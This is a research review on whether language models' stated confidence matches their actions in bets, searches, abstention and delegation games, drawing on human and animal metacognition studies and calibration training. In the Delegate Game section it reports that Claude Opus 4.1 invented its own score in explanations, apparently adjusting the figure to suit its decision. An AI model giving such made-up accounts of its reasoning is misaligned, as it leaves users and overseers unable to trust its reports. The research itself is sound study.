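| GPT-4o | 0.84 | |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.56 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | |
| Mistral Small | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.59 |

The GPT models did best here, although they often bet on the wrong side, so a model's consistency in one kind of decision is evidently a poor predictor of its consistency in another.

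The averages also hide large differences. On SimpleQA, Llama scored −0.89 (almost perfectly irrational) with answer-probability confidence and +0.64 (fairly sensible) with sampled confidence, although the challenges were the same. This is the strongest evidence in the study that part of the gap comes from the measurements. But the good scores for sampled confidence may partly result from the method, because a model that keeps giving the same answer in repeated samples is likely to repeat it after a challenge, whether or not it evaluates its confidence.

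The three open models' behaviour also changed with their instructions. When Pal and colleagues told them to add a percentage confidence to each answer, the average score rose by 0.19 with sampled confidence but by only 0.01 with answer-probability confidence. Telling them to stick to beliefs they were confident in and be flexible about others raised the score by 0.12 with sampled confidence and 0.06 with answer-probability confidence.

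### Calibration and consistency

Pal and colleagues found that models' calibration was only weakly related, on average, to how consistently they acted on their confidence. They ranked the models on both for each combination of experiment and confidence measure, treating the two utilities for bets separately. The eight rank correlations ranged from −0.46 to 0.69 and averaged 0.17. Consistency was more closely related to performance on the task, with an average correlation of 0.51.

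The 0.17 is weak evidence in either direction. With seven models, a single rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 before it is unlikely to be due to chance, and the sampled scores cover only three models. The eight correlations also come from the same few models, so averaging them adds less evidence than averaging independent results would.

Calibration may be only weakly linked to the search and challenge scores, because it depends on the level of confidence, while those scores, like the AUROC, depend only on its rank order. A model can also act in line with its confidence estimates when they are badly wrong, as GPT-oss-120B largely did in Kumaran's experiment.

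Pal and colleagues also averaged the results for each measure of confidence. Sampled confidence had the highest consistency (0.61), followed by answer-probability (0.47) and stated confidence (0.36), but these averages come from different experiments. The average for sampled confidence covers only the open models' replies to challenges, where it was still higher than the average for answer-probability confidence in the same models (0.41). Stated confidence was measured only in the bets and searches, so its low average does not show that it would have done worse than sampled confidence in the same task.

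### How noise weakens a correlation

Even if a report and an action both came from exactly the same internal state, they would not agree perfectly unless both measured that state without error. Psychologists express the error through a measure's reliability, which is the share of its variation that reflects real differences and not noise. (This is a property of a measurement, unlike the reliability of a faculty such as sight.) The correlation that a researcher can expect to observe is

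observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of report × reliability of action).

Unreliable measures can make stated confidence and behaviour seem to agree only partly when they agree fully. If the two measures have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.45 and the true correlation is 1, the observed correlation is √(0.8 × 0.45), or 0.6.

Those two values are realistic for people. In *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery*, participants took a large set of tests twice, and the average reliability was 0.80 for questionnaires and 0.45 for behavioural tasks. *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?* (Dang, King and Inzlicht, 2020) gives one reason for the difference: psychologists designed many tasks to produce the same effect in nearly everyone. In the Stroop task, for example, almost all people are slower to name the ink colour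 when the word "green" is printed in red. This consistency makes the effect easy to reproduce but leaves little variation between people for a correlation to detect.

Noise explains only part of the weak correlation between self-report and behaviour. Dang and colleagues report average correlations of only 0 to 0.20 for self-control, empathy, emotional intelligence, risk preference and creativity. If the two measures had reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.45, an observed correlation of 0.20 would mean a true correlation of about 0.33. Correcting for noise sometimes does not raise the correlation at all, and some reliable tasks still barely correlate with questionnaires. Dang and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of measure often capture different things. A task usually records how well people do when they try their hardest in an artificial situation, while a questionnaire records how they say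 they usually behave. People with manipulative or callous personalities, for instance, do as well as others on reliable tests of empathy but describe themselves as less empathetic, apparently because they are able to empathise but not inclined to.

Both problems can affect language models. If a model rates nearly every answer at 90%, its reports vary little, just as people vary little in the Stroop task. And a model answers a question about confidence with an estimate, but its response to an offer to search also depends on what it has learned about using tools. With models, though, researchers have the advantage of being able to repeat a measurement in a fresh conversation, without the model remembering the last one. Averaging four independent repetitions of a measure with a reliability of 0.45 raises its reliability to about 0.77, which raises the ceiling on the observed correlation from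 0.6 to 0.78.

Pal and colleagues' search and challenge scores average over the questions in each group, so noise in single decisions lowers them less than it would lower a correlation across individual questions. With enough questions, random errors would flatten the trend but not reverse it, so a score such as Llama's −0.89 needs another explanation.

### When a report cannot be the belief behind a choice

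Pal and colleagues specify the utility that a model should maximise. Yamin and colleagues instead look for patterns that no utility maximiser would show if it believed the reported probability, whatever its goals. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

Suppose a model reports a 30% probability of illness for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them turn out to be ill. If the model acts on that 30% belief, it weighs the same odds and the same consequences for every patient. Its choices may still vary at random, but it should not diagnose illness more often in the ill patients than in the healthy ones. If it diagnoses illness in 20 of the 30 ill patients and only 7 of the 70 healthy ones, its choices must reflect information that is missing from its reports. An observer who already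 knows the reported probability should not be able to predict the outcome any better by also seeing the action. This condition can hold even if the reports are inaccurate, or if the model is averse to risk or exaggerates small probabilities.

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout on four tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. A statistical test of the condition found violations in all 16 combinations of model and task. To judge the size of the violations, the researchers compared predictions of each action from the reported probability alone with predictions from both the probability and the true outcome. Adding the outcome improved the predictions by 0 to 23%, with clear improvements in 12 of the 16 combinations. The two methods sometimes disagree. Llama-4 Scout on crying had the largest violation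 by the statistical test, but the improvement from adding the outcome was indistinguishable from zero.

A violation shows only that the report does not exactly match the belief behind the action. If a model rounds estimates of 26% and 34% to 30% but acts on the unrounded figures, it fails the test even though its reports are nearly right. Random noise in the reports also causes failures. Passing also proves little, because a model that reported random numbers and chose at random would pass.

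A mistake might also be worse for some patients than for others, so Yamin and colleagues repeated the comparison with the patients' recorded features included. The outcome still improved the predictions in 12 combinations. This is hard to interpret, because the models saw only those features, not the outcome. If the predictions had fully accounted for the features, adding the outcome could not have improved them for any model, rational or not. The remaining improvements probably mean that the statistical control was incomplete.

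Another of their tests resembles the one that Pal and colleagues applied to bets. Among patients whom a model either diagnosed or cleared, the share diagnosed should not fall as the reported probability rises. The models showed significant violations in only one of the 16 combinations (Llama-4 Scout on diabetes). Violations were more common when one of the options was to defer, though GPT-5 with high reasoning had none.

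A model can choose a diagnosis mostly by which outcome it thinks is more likely, but a bet requires it to compare its estimate with a price. The better results for diagnosis fit the idea that models in the betting experiment neglected the price. They could also reflect differences between the models in the two studies, since most of those in the diagnosis study are newer.

### Trust in human experts and algorithms

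Researchers can use the same method to study trust in others. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) asked eight 2024 models to rate their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm on a scale of 1 to 100 for each of 27 tasks, such as diagnosing a disease or recommending music. All eight rated the human higher on average, by 5 to 31 points.

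They then offered the models a $100 bet on six tasks. For example, a model saw ten past predictions by a cardiologist and ten by an algorithm, along with the outcomes. One of the two was right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and each was the better one in half of the trials. An unbiased model would have bet on the algorithm half the time, but the models did so in 53% to 70% of trials, depending on the task. When the human was better, the smaller model in each family still bet on the algorithm about two thirds of the time, while the larger models made this mistake much less often.

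The two measures differ slightly because the models gave their ratings without seeing any track record. A model could reasonably trust cardiologists in general and still bet against one with a poor record. But if the models trusted humans more, their mistakes in reading the records should have favoured the humans, and instead they favoured the algorithms. When Bo and colleagues labelled both predictors as algorithms, the models showed no consistent preference, so the human label seems to have caused the bias.

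In January 2026, the researchers repeated the study with six newer models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4 families. The average difference between the trust ratings was close to zero for all but GPT-5, which rated algorithms slightly higher. The newer models mostly bet on the better predictor. The remaining mismatch was slightly reversed, with the models favouring algorithms more in their ratings than in their bets. A gap between what models say and what they choose may therefore shrink or change direction in the next generation.

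### Hidden information and newer models

No study seems to have repeated Pal and colleagues' three experiments with models from late 2026. The closest evidence on recent models comes from games in which a model has to act on something it cannot see.

Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, used a version of chess in which players can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece. Capturing the royal piece wins the game. On each turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for which of its opponent's pieces was royal, and the software recorded which piece actually was. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it had given more than a 50% chance of being royal, and only one was. Four other configurations did better, up to 4 out of 8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the samples were very small.

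These figures measure calibration rather than consistency, since a model that captures a piece it believes to be royal is acting consistently even if the belief is wrong. To test consistency, Joshi examined 91 captures and found that the model had named the captured piece as a candidate for the royal piece in only 24, no more than chance would produce. But players capture pieces for many reasons, so capturing a piece the model thinks is probably not royal doesn't contradict its stated belief. It would be more clearly inconsistent for the model to leave alone a piece it thinks is probably royal when capturing that piece would win the game.

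In the follow-up study *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs* (2026), Joshi tested Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6, asking for the move and the probabilities separately. The models captured the royal piece on 204 of the 232 turns when it was open to capture and they had correctly given it at least a 50% chance of being royal. In the older games, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had done so on one of six such turns. The newer models' moves therefore usually matched their stated beliefs when those beliefs were confident and correct. This does not prove that the stated probabilities guided the moves, because the figures leave out confident beliefs that were wrong, and a piece that looks royal may also be worth capturing for ordinary reasons.

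The follow-up also shows that such results depend heavily on the set-up. With the original software and prompts, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's probabilities were again clearly worse than spreading the chances equally over all the opponent's pieces. Most of this deficit disappeared on the same day with a rebuilt set-up that included separate requests and more reasoning. The newer models did slightly better than an equal spread. In the earlier study, none of the predictors Joshi tested had reliably beaten an equal spread against this opponent, which timed its transfers of royal status partly at random.

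Reasoning before acting may bring actions closer to beliefs. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-20b navigate a small text maze. They decoded from its activations where it believed it was, inferred from its choices how much it valued each position, and computed how much value it lost by not taking the best step. The loss fell from 0.467 when the model had to move at once to 0.268 when it could reason first. However, the inferred values predicted the model's choice among four directions only 29% of the time before reasoning and 45% after it, so part of the measured gap may come from misjudging what the model valued. Okcu and colleagues also describe three clearer cases, in which the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and chose it anyway.

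*Instrumenting Failure* (2026) compared the stated beliefs of three open models with their moves in games of hidden information and found low agreement. When the models' moves responded to the state of the game, they matched the stated beliefs more often than chance by 19 percentage points for a Qwen model and 17 for a Mistral model, but no more often than chance for OLMo. The request for beliefs included an instruction to assume an opponent who could not be exploited, and the request for a move did not, so some of the mismatch could come from the models assuming a different opponent when they moved.

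## Whether such behaviour requires a model to monitor itself

Even when a model's choices match its stated confidence, both could depend on how hard the question looks. A student who skips the longest question in an exam may realise that they can't answer it, or may skip long questions out of habit. The habit works fairly well because long questions tend to be hard, but it doesn't use any information about what the student knows. Similarly, a model that declines obscure questions or looks them up could be responding only to their obscurity. Kumaran and colleagues controlled for several signs of difficulty in their abstention experiments, but no list of controls is sure to include every cue a model has learned.

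There are two accounts of how a model might use information about its own answer. On a first-order account, confidence is just the strength of the evidence for the answer. On a second-order account, which the neuroscientists Stephen Fleming and Nathaniel Daw developed in 2017, the system evaluates whether its own decision might be mistaken, and can use information that did not go into the decision.

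The accounts differ most clearly when there are only two options. Suppose someone glimpses a sky and calls it blue, and such glimpses are right 70% of the time. On a first-order account their confidence is 70%. It could never be below 50%, because they would then have said grey. Now suppose that a separate process in the same person, which is right 80% of the time and makes independent mistakes, favours grey. The odds that "blue" was right are

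(0.7 / 0.3) ÷ (0.8 / 0.2) = 0.58,

which is a probability of 37%. The person can now judge that they have probably just made a mistake. A first-order account can explain this only if evidence keeps arriving after the choice. The test works less well with many options, since even the best of them can have a probability below 50%. Gemma 3's rejection of about a third of its wrong trivia answers is therefore compatible with both accounts.

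### Animals that skip a test

Psychologists faced this problem with animals, which cannot report their confidence. In the 1990s, J. David Smith and colleagues began giving animals perceptual tasks, such as telling a high tone from slightly lower ones, with an extra response that skipped the trial. The animals skipped mostly the difficult trials. However, an animal could learn that tones near the boundary rarely earn food and skip them without feeling unsure.

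Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, tested memory instead. A monkey saw a picture and, after a delay, could take a test on it or decline the test and get a less preferred food. It had to decide before the test pictures appeared, so nothing on the screen could indicate whether it remembered. On some trials it had to take the test. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, which studies an Arctic fox and also reviews this work, reports that the monkeys declined more tests after long delays and remained accurate on the long-delay tests they chose to take.

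The comparison between chosen and forced tests matters most. Say a monkey gets 60 out of 100 forced tests right. If it declines 40 out of another 100 at random, it should still get 60% of the rest right. But if it would have got only 12 of the 40 declined tests right, it will get 48 of the remaining 60 right, or 80%. The monkey could use the length of the delay as an outside cue, but that cannot explain such a difference among tests with the same delay.

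Other results count against the explanation that the monkeys only learned responses to particular pictures or sounds. According to the review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, monkeys tended to decline the test when the experimenter had shown them no picture to remember, though they could have simply noticed that the picture was missing. Some monkeys that learned to decline in one task also did so appropriately in new ones. In an experiment by Kornell, Son and Terrace, monkeys answered first and then chose between a risky bet and a small certain reward, and they took the risky bet more often after right answers. Hampton (2019) concludes that some, but not all, of this behaviour seems to depend on introspection of private mental states.

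The philosopher Peter Carruthers argued in 2008 that an animal can succeed in opt-out experiments without thinking about its own mind, using only beliefs and desires of different strengths. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to a monkey, a wrong one −1 and skipping 0.2. By the same arithmetic as for a model that may abstain, the monkey should answer "high" only if it is more than 60% sure that the tone is high. At 55% it should skip. It can do this with a belief about the tone alone, without any belief about how sure it is. The argument extends to Hampton's monkeys if a faint memory of a picture produces only a weak expectation of reward.

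Carruthers's argument is strong against the claim that opting out proves self-reflection, but it does not support the view that the animal responds only to the stimulus. The strength of a memory is a property of the animal, and two monkeys could see the same picture, wait equally long and differ in whether they remember it. An opt-out experiment can therefore show that an animal uses private information about its own state without showing that it represents that state as its own.

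### GY's reports and wagers

People can report as well as bet, and one patient's reports did not match his bets. GY lost almost all of the primary visual cortex in his left hemisphere after a traffic accident at age eight, and says he cannot see to his right. Yet he can often tell stimuli there apart when he has to guess, an ability called blindsight.

Persaud and colleagues (2011), in *Awareness-related activity in prefrontal and parietal cortices in blindsight*, showed GY two gratings and had him judge whether the vertical one was above or below the horizontal one. They made the gratings much fainter in his normal field so that he did about equally well in his normal and blind fields. In some blocks of trials he said whether he had seen the gratings. In others he either staked money on his answer or took a coin flip. *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (Thorat and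 Chopra, 2026) gives the results.

| | Normal field | Blind field |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 76% | 79% |
| Reported seeing the stimuli | 43% | 3% |
| Staked money on the answer | 66% | 69% |
| Correlation of wager with accuracy | 0.52 | 0.30 |

If these are ordinary correlations between two yes-or-no variables, the figures imply that GY bet money on about 80% of his right answers and 22% of his wrong ones in the normal field, and about 76% and 42% in the blind field. He was equally willing to bet in both fields, but in the blind field he was worse at telling which answers to bet on.

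GY's overall betting rate was closer to his actual accuracy in his blind field than his reports were. The reports alone would suggest that he could hardly use that field. But the reports and bets measure different things. GY was asked whether he saw something, and a person can sincerely deny seeing a grating while believing that their guesses are usually right. He also reported and bet in separate blocks, so the results cannot show whether he bet more wisely on the few blind-field stimuli he said he saw.

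Because accuracy was matched, the case is also relevant to second-order evaluation. If the same evidence determined both the answer and the bet, equal accuracy and equal willingness to bet should produce roughly equal correlations. The lower correlation in the blind field suggests that GY's bets there depended on something else, or on a noisier copy of the evidence. Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, infer that GY knew in general how well he did in the blind field but could not directly assess single trials. "Could not" is too strong for a correlation of 0.30, and the evidence comes from only one patient.

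Phillips, in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, explains the reports differently, arguing that patients like GY have severely degraded conscious vision and are unusually reluctant to call it seeing. This reluctance is like a high caution threshold applied to reports. Michel and Lau reply that a generally cautious person would also have bet less often in the blind field, and GY did not. That rules out general caution, but GY could still have applied a stricter standard for the word "see" to strange experiences.

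Wagers are also an indirect measure of awareness. *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering* reports that changing the size of a wager changes how often people bet, and so how aware they appear to be. Comparing GY's wagers between his two visual fields reduces this problem, since his dislike of losing money should have affected both.

### The Delegate Game

In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) adapted the animal experiments for 17 language models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. He gave them science questions from GPQA and factual questions from SimpleQA, both in multiple-choice and short-answer form, and recorded which they got right.

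In the Delegate Game, a model first sees 50 questions, its own answers to them, and whether an imaginary teammate got each one right. It must then answer each new question or pass it to the teammate, to maximise the team's score. A model that can predict which questions it is likely to get wrong should delegate those. The game doesn't involve confidence ratings, so the model cannot do well by imitating the way people talk about confidence.

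Ackerman controlled for signs of difficulty when testing whether models chose to answer the questions they had previously got right. The controls were subject, answer type, human difficulty ratings for the GPQA questions, question length and the proportion of non-letter characters. For models that provided token probabilities, he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

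He measured the result with a partial correlation, which removes what two variables share with a third. For a single control it is

(r₁₂ − r₁₃r₂₃) / √[(1 − r₁₃²)(1 − r₂₃²)],

where 1 is having been right before, 2 is choosing to answer and 3 is looking easy. If being right has a correlation of 0.40 with answering and 0.50 with looking easy, and answering has a correlation of 0.60 with looking easy, the partial correlation is 0.10 / 0.69, or about 0.14. Most of the apparent self-knowledge in this example came from the look of the questions.

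Many models had partial correlations clearly above zero, but the highest was only 0.3, and few models succeeded on all four sets of questions. Newer models generally did better, although GPT-5 without reasoning and Claude Opus 4.1 did not stand out. Accuracy is a demanding standard, because a model may act on its uncertainty even if that uncertainty predicts its errors poorly. Ackerman therefore also used entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability evenly over the options. Most models with available probabilities delegated more on multiple-choice questions where their entropy had been high. The strongest partial correlation was nearly 0.5.

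Signs of difficulty often predicted delegation at least as well as these internal measures did. Models also misused these signs, and nearly 30% of those that significantly predicted delegation predicted it in the wrong direction. For instance, several models tended to delegate questions with numerical answers although they were better than average at them. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised the team's score above what the better player would have scored alone, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA.

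A model may have information about itself and still get weak results. OpenAI's models were nearly always biased towards answering, and some models hesitated to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record. On questions they chose to answer, models changed their earlier answer nearly 30% of the time, so their uncertainty during the game may have differed from what Ackerman measured.

Potential answers may also compete directly with the option to delegate. If no answer has a high probability, a model could output the letter for "delegate" without evaluating the answers at all. Ackerman tested this by having selected models first give only their decision, then showing them the question again if they had chosen to answer. The effect shrank but generally remained, so direct competition does not fully explain it. A first-order account could still be right, since weak evidence for any answer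 could lower the value of answering.

Ackerman also asked models how likely they were to get each question right, and compared these ratings with their decisions to delegate. In most cases the ratings were more closely related to signs of difficulty than the decisions were, and less closely related to entropy. So the decisions generally contained more information about the models' uncertainty than the ratings did. But entropy is calculated from answer probabilities, and Kumaran found that stated confidence also contains information that those probabilities lack. A rating could therefore score badly by Ackerman's standard because it reflects some other internal state.

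Claude Opus 4.1's explanations for its decisions were even less informative. It tracked its teammate's score reasonably well but sometimes made up its own score, giving 22% in one reply and 64% in another. It seemed to adjust the figure to suit the decision.

### The Second Chance Game

A model might be able to detect that it is unsure without being able to predict which answer it would give. Ackerman's other game tests the second ability. The model is shown a question it has answered before, but not its answer. It is told that the answer was wrong, whether or not it was, and has to choose a different one. To do this reliably, it has to work out what it would have said.

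Models also change their answers for no good reason, so Ackerman ran a version in which the earlier answer had merely been "lost in transmission". The score is

(change rate in the game − change rate in the neutral version) / (100% − change rate in the neutral version).

If a model changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 50% in the game, it scores 30 / 80, or 0.375. A model that always avoided its earlier answer would score 1. The best models scored about 0.5.

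A model could also change its answers more often by guessing, picking implausible options or answering more randomly. Ackerman checked for these in 12 models, counting thinking and non-thinking versions separately, on multiple-choice questions. A model that guesses should do no better than chance on questions it originally got wrong. One that picks implausible options should rarely switch to its original second choice. One that answers more randomly should have higher entropy than before. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed their answers more often than in the neutral version and passed all three checks on both sets of questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without reasoning did so only on GPQA. Grok 3 and Qwen 3 failed only the entropy check, on both sets.

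These checks do not test for a simpler strategy. Learning that any test-taker got a question wrong is a reason to avoid its most tempting option. A model using this strategy would often switch to its original second choice, stay above chance on questions it had got wrong and need no extra randomness. It would also switch most readily when the top two options were close, and Ackerman found that models changed more of the answers they had been unsure about. One could test this by telling the model that a different model's answer was wrong. If its answers changed just as often, the game would not show that it was modelling itself.

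### Predictors that see only the input

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for introspection. A report must depend on internal information that the input alone does not provide, which they call privileged access. It must also come from a second-order computation, one that represents something about the model's own processing. They did not test Ackerman's games, but their main control applies to any claim that a model monitors itself.

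Ji-An and colleagues found that models could learn to predict labels based on the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues repeated one version of the task with short first-person sentences, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". They recorded Llama-3.1-8B's activations for 900 sentences and found the direction in which these varied most. They then labelled new sentences high or low according to how far their activations lay along that direction. The model saw some of these sentences with their labels and had to label others. It did much better than chance, which seems to require access to its activations.

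For the control, the researchers took the numbers that represent each word before the model's first layer processes them, and averaged them over each sentence. They trained a linear classifier to predict the labels from these averages, using about as many labelled examples as the model had received. The classifier matched or beat the model without access to later activations, so the task does not require such access. The labels came from inside the model, but they largely reflected what the sentences were about or how people had worded them.

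A similar control worked for labels that measured how strongly a model held to a fact against a contradictory claim. A classifier that saw only two names from the prompt, such as "France" and "Rome", predicted one set of Llama-3-70B's labels with 50% accuracy, compared with the model's 46%. The classifier could not tell from the names alone that there was a contradiction.

A model doesn't have to solve a task in the easiest way, so the control shows only that success doesn't prove privileged access, which is all Singh and colleagues claim. Another of their controls comes closer to testing what the model does. It shuffles the sentences' labels before using them to find a direction in the activations. The resulting direction is arbitrary, so the topic no longer reveals the label, and the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label. But this test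 may be too hard. Nobody would expect people to report the average activity of a random set of neurons, even though they can tell when they are tired.

The control can also be too strong. A model's input determines its activations, so a perfect copy could predict all of them from the input alone. A fair comparison therefore has to limit the predictor. Song and colleagues propose that a model has privileged access only if it is more reliable about itself than any process available to an outsider that uses the same amount of computation or less. A linear classifier uses far less computation than Llama, so Llama clearly fails this test if it is less reliable about itself than the classifier is.

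By this standard Ackerman's controls are rather weak, because question length, topic and the other descriptors capture much less than a classifier trained on the full text could. Such a classifier might account for some of the remaining correlation of up to 0.3, and Ackerman accepts that he may not have removed every outside cue. He also notes that training may have taught some models which kinds of question they get wrong. That would be knowledge about themselves, but they could apply it without monitoring themselves as they answer.

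Experiments in which researchers inject a concept into a model's activations avoid the problem of privileged access, because the input does not reveal the injection. But a model could detect that something is odd without detecting that anyone has changed its activations. Singh and colleagues added trials without injections, in which they instead prompted the model to be obsessed with a concept. Gemma 3 27B, the only model clearly able to report injected thoughts in the grey-image experiment, called 49% of these trials injections. It gave that answer on only 11% of trials with real injections and never on ordinary trials. When the researchers offered "prompt manipulation" as a third answer, none of the models reliably distinguished it from injection.

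Even a model that did so might not meet the second-order condition. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations are unusually large. The rule would often be correct, but it would only be responding to the size of the activations, as a thermostat responds to temperature. Better evidence would be an internal state that responds to many kinds of abnormal processing, affects other behaviour such as hedging, and remains accurate when the usual cue is missing.

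One can also reject the second-order condition as too strict. In later work Carruthers argues that people know their own minds by the same kind of inference they use to understand others. If so, a model that infers its chances of error from indirect signs does nothing fundamentally different from what a person does. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this view and criticise the stronger claim that models have a dedicated ability to inspect their internal states. Privileged access is the more important condition for deciding whether a model's choices show trust in a faculty, because without it the model may be responding to the question alone.

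### Errors on questions that look alike

A suitable test would compare questions that look equally hard from their text. Suppose a researcher trains a classifier to predict a model's errors from the text of questions, then selects 100 new questions on which it gives the model a 60% chance of being right. When the model has to answer, it gets 60 right and 40 wrong. If it declines 30% of each group when allowed to, its choices are no evidence that it uses anything beyond how the questions look. If it declines 15% of those it would get right and 50% of those it would get wrong, it is using information that the classifier lacks.

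Researchers could also compare two models on the same questions, including some that model A usually gets right and model B wrong, and others with the reverse pattern. If both models decline whatever looks hard, they should decline mostly the same questions. If each tracks its own errors, A should decline more of the questions that B can answer, and B more of those that A can answer. Both models receive the same text, so its difficulty cannot explain such a reversal. The models might still have learned different rules about which topics to avoid, so the questions would also need to match on each model's predicted chance of error.

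A test of self-monitoring in vision would need images that match in content, blur, contrast and anything else a simple image classifier could use to predict the model's errors. Of the vision experiments described so far, Kumaran and colleagues' contrast task comes closest, because it compared Qwen2.5-VL's confidence and errors among images with equally large contrast differences. But those images still differed in their exact noise patterns, and a classifier trained on the full images might have predicted the same errors.

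Suppose a model passed such a test on blurred street signs, declining to answer on those it would misread and answering on others that looked no clearer. A first-order account could still explain this, since the model might have weaker evidence for its wrong answers. But its choices would depend on how well it had read each sign, not just on the blur. Behaviour must show at least this dependence to count as trust in the model's own sight.

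## Whether changing what a model says changes what it does, and the reverse

Even if a model's choices depended on how well it had read each street sign, its statements about its sight could have another source. The two could still be correlated because a third factor affected both, as the topic might in the abstention experiments by Kumaran and colleagues. A stronger test is to change one and see whether the other changes too. If reports and choices both depend on the same estimate of the model's accuracy, training that corrects this estimate should change both, even if it rewards only one.

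Training a model to state a different confidence and then checking whether its choices change can mislead in either direction. Training adjusts many parameters at once, so it might change statements and choices separately. It might also change the number the model states without changing the estimate behind it, and then the choices would stay the same even if both had drawn on that estimate before. A specific change is more informative than a general one. If a model learns to state 40% instead of 90% for questions about rivers, and its choices draw on the same estimate, it should start looking up answers to those questions rather than to questions of every kind.

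### Rewarding an accurate number

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that earned more. The usual reward for question answering is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the model's confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model also state a confidence q between 0 and 1, and subtract a penalty for inaccuracy:

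reward = correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on q, and (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p, so the model gets the lowest average penalty by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.7 and 0.25 for stating 0.9.

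An honest model with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p), or p², so it also maximizes its reward by giving the answer most likely to be right. Some other penalties lack this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest model with a 25% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.31, but would get 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues tried both penalties on a toy task in which the model had to guess which of five outcomes would come next, but could give an invalid answer with zero confidence. With the logarithmic penalty, it almost always gave the invalid answer. With the squared penalty, it kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time.

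In the toy task, a reward for confidence changed whether the model answered, but only because not answering scored higher. Under the squared penalty, by contrast, a non-answer scores at most 0 and a guess scores p² on average, so this training gives no incentive to abstain, however low the model's stated confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to state its confidence more accurately, using questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Compared with training for right answers alone, their reward lowered the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69, while the accuracy of the answers stayed almost the same. On six other sets of questions, it lowered the calibration error from 0.46 to 0.21. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward.

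Damani and colleagues also used the model's stated confidence to weight votes among several answers, but a program did the weighting. In their main experiments, the model could not decline, search or respond to a challenge, so the results do not show whether it made better choices when its stated confidence was more accurate.

### A number scored as a set of choices

The reward is more closely related to abstention than it looks. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, start from a quiz in which a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses t / (1 − t) and abstaining earns 0, so that answering pays only above a confidence of t. Imagine one such quiz for every t between 0 and 1. If a model states a confidence of q, the scorer treats it as answering in every quiz with t below q and abstaining in the rest.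 Tan and colleagues prove that adding up the scores, with any positive weighting of the quizzes, rewards honest confidence. If the weight is 2(1 − t), the totals are

right answer: ∫₀^q 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − q)²

wrong answer: −∫₀^q 2t dt = −q².

Damani and colleagues use exactly these rewards, so their training scores the model's stated confidence as if it were a complete policy for when to answer. But the scorer derives the choices from that number, and the model never makes them itself. The model could learn to write 0.4 after an answer and still give that answer in a new conversation where a mistake loses three points. This is realistic, since many of the models in earlier experiments barely responded to announced penalties.

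### From a number to a choice between questions

In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) tested whether training models to state their confidence more accurately also leads them to make better simple choices. They sampled several answers to each training question, measured how often the most common one came up, and looked up how accurate answers with that level of agreement had been. They then trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to state this accuracy as their confidence. On new questions from the training subjects, GPT-4.1-mini's calibration error fell by 0.57 and its AUROC rose by 0.17. On unfamiliar medical, legal and trick questions, its AUROC rose by 0.05.

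The models also had to pick which of two questions they were more likely to get right. Training on numbers did not help GPT-4.1-mini choose. Its score for picking the question it answered more consistently fell by 0.02, and its score for picking the one it got right did not change. There was room to improve, because training on these choices raised the consistency score from about 0.60 to 0.67 on the unfamiliar subjects. That training did not improve the numbers.

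Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learned two separate routines. If both tasks had used one estimate, training that improved it should have improved both. Training on both tasks together gave GPT-4.1-mini better numbers and better choices than training on either alone. In Llama, it improved the numbers but made the choices slightly worse than training on choices alone.

Picking a question is a weak example of acting on confidence, since the model answers both questions either way and loses nothing by picking badly. The result therefore does not show whether a retrained model would search or abstain differently. But since the improvement did not carry over between two judgements about the same questions, it would be rash to assume that it carries over to searching or to standing by an answer.

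### Rewarding abstention itself

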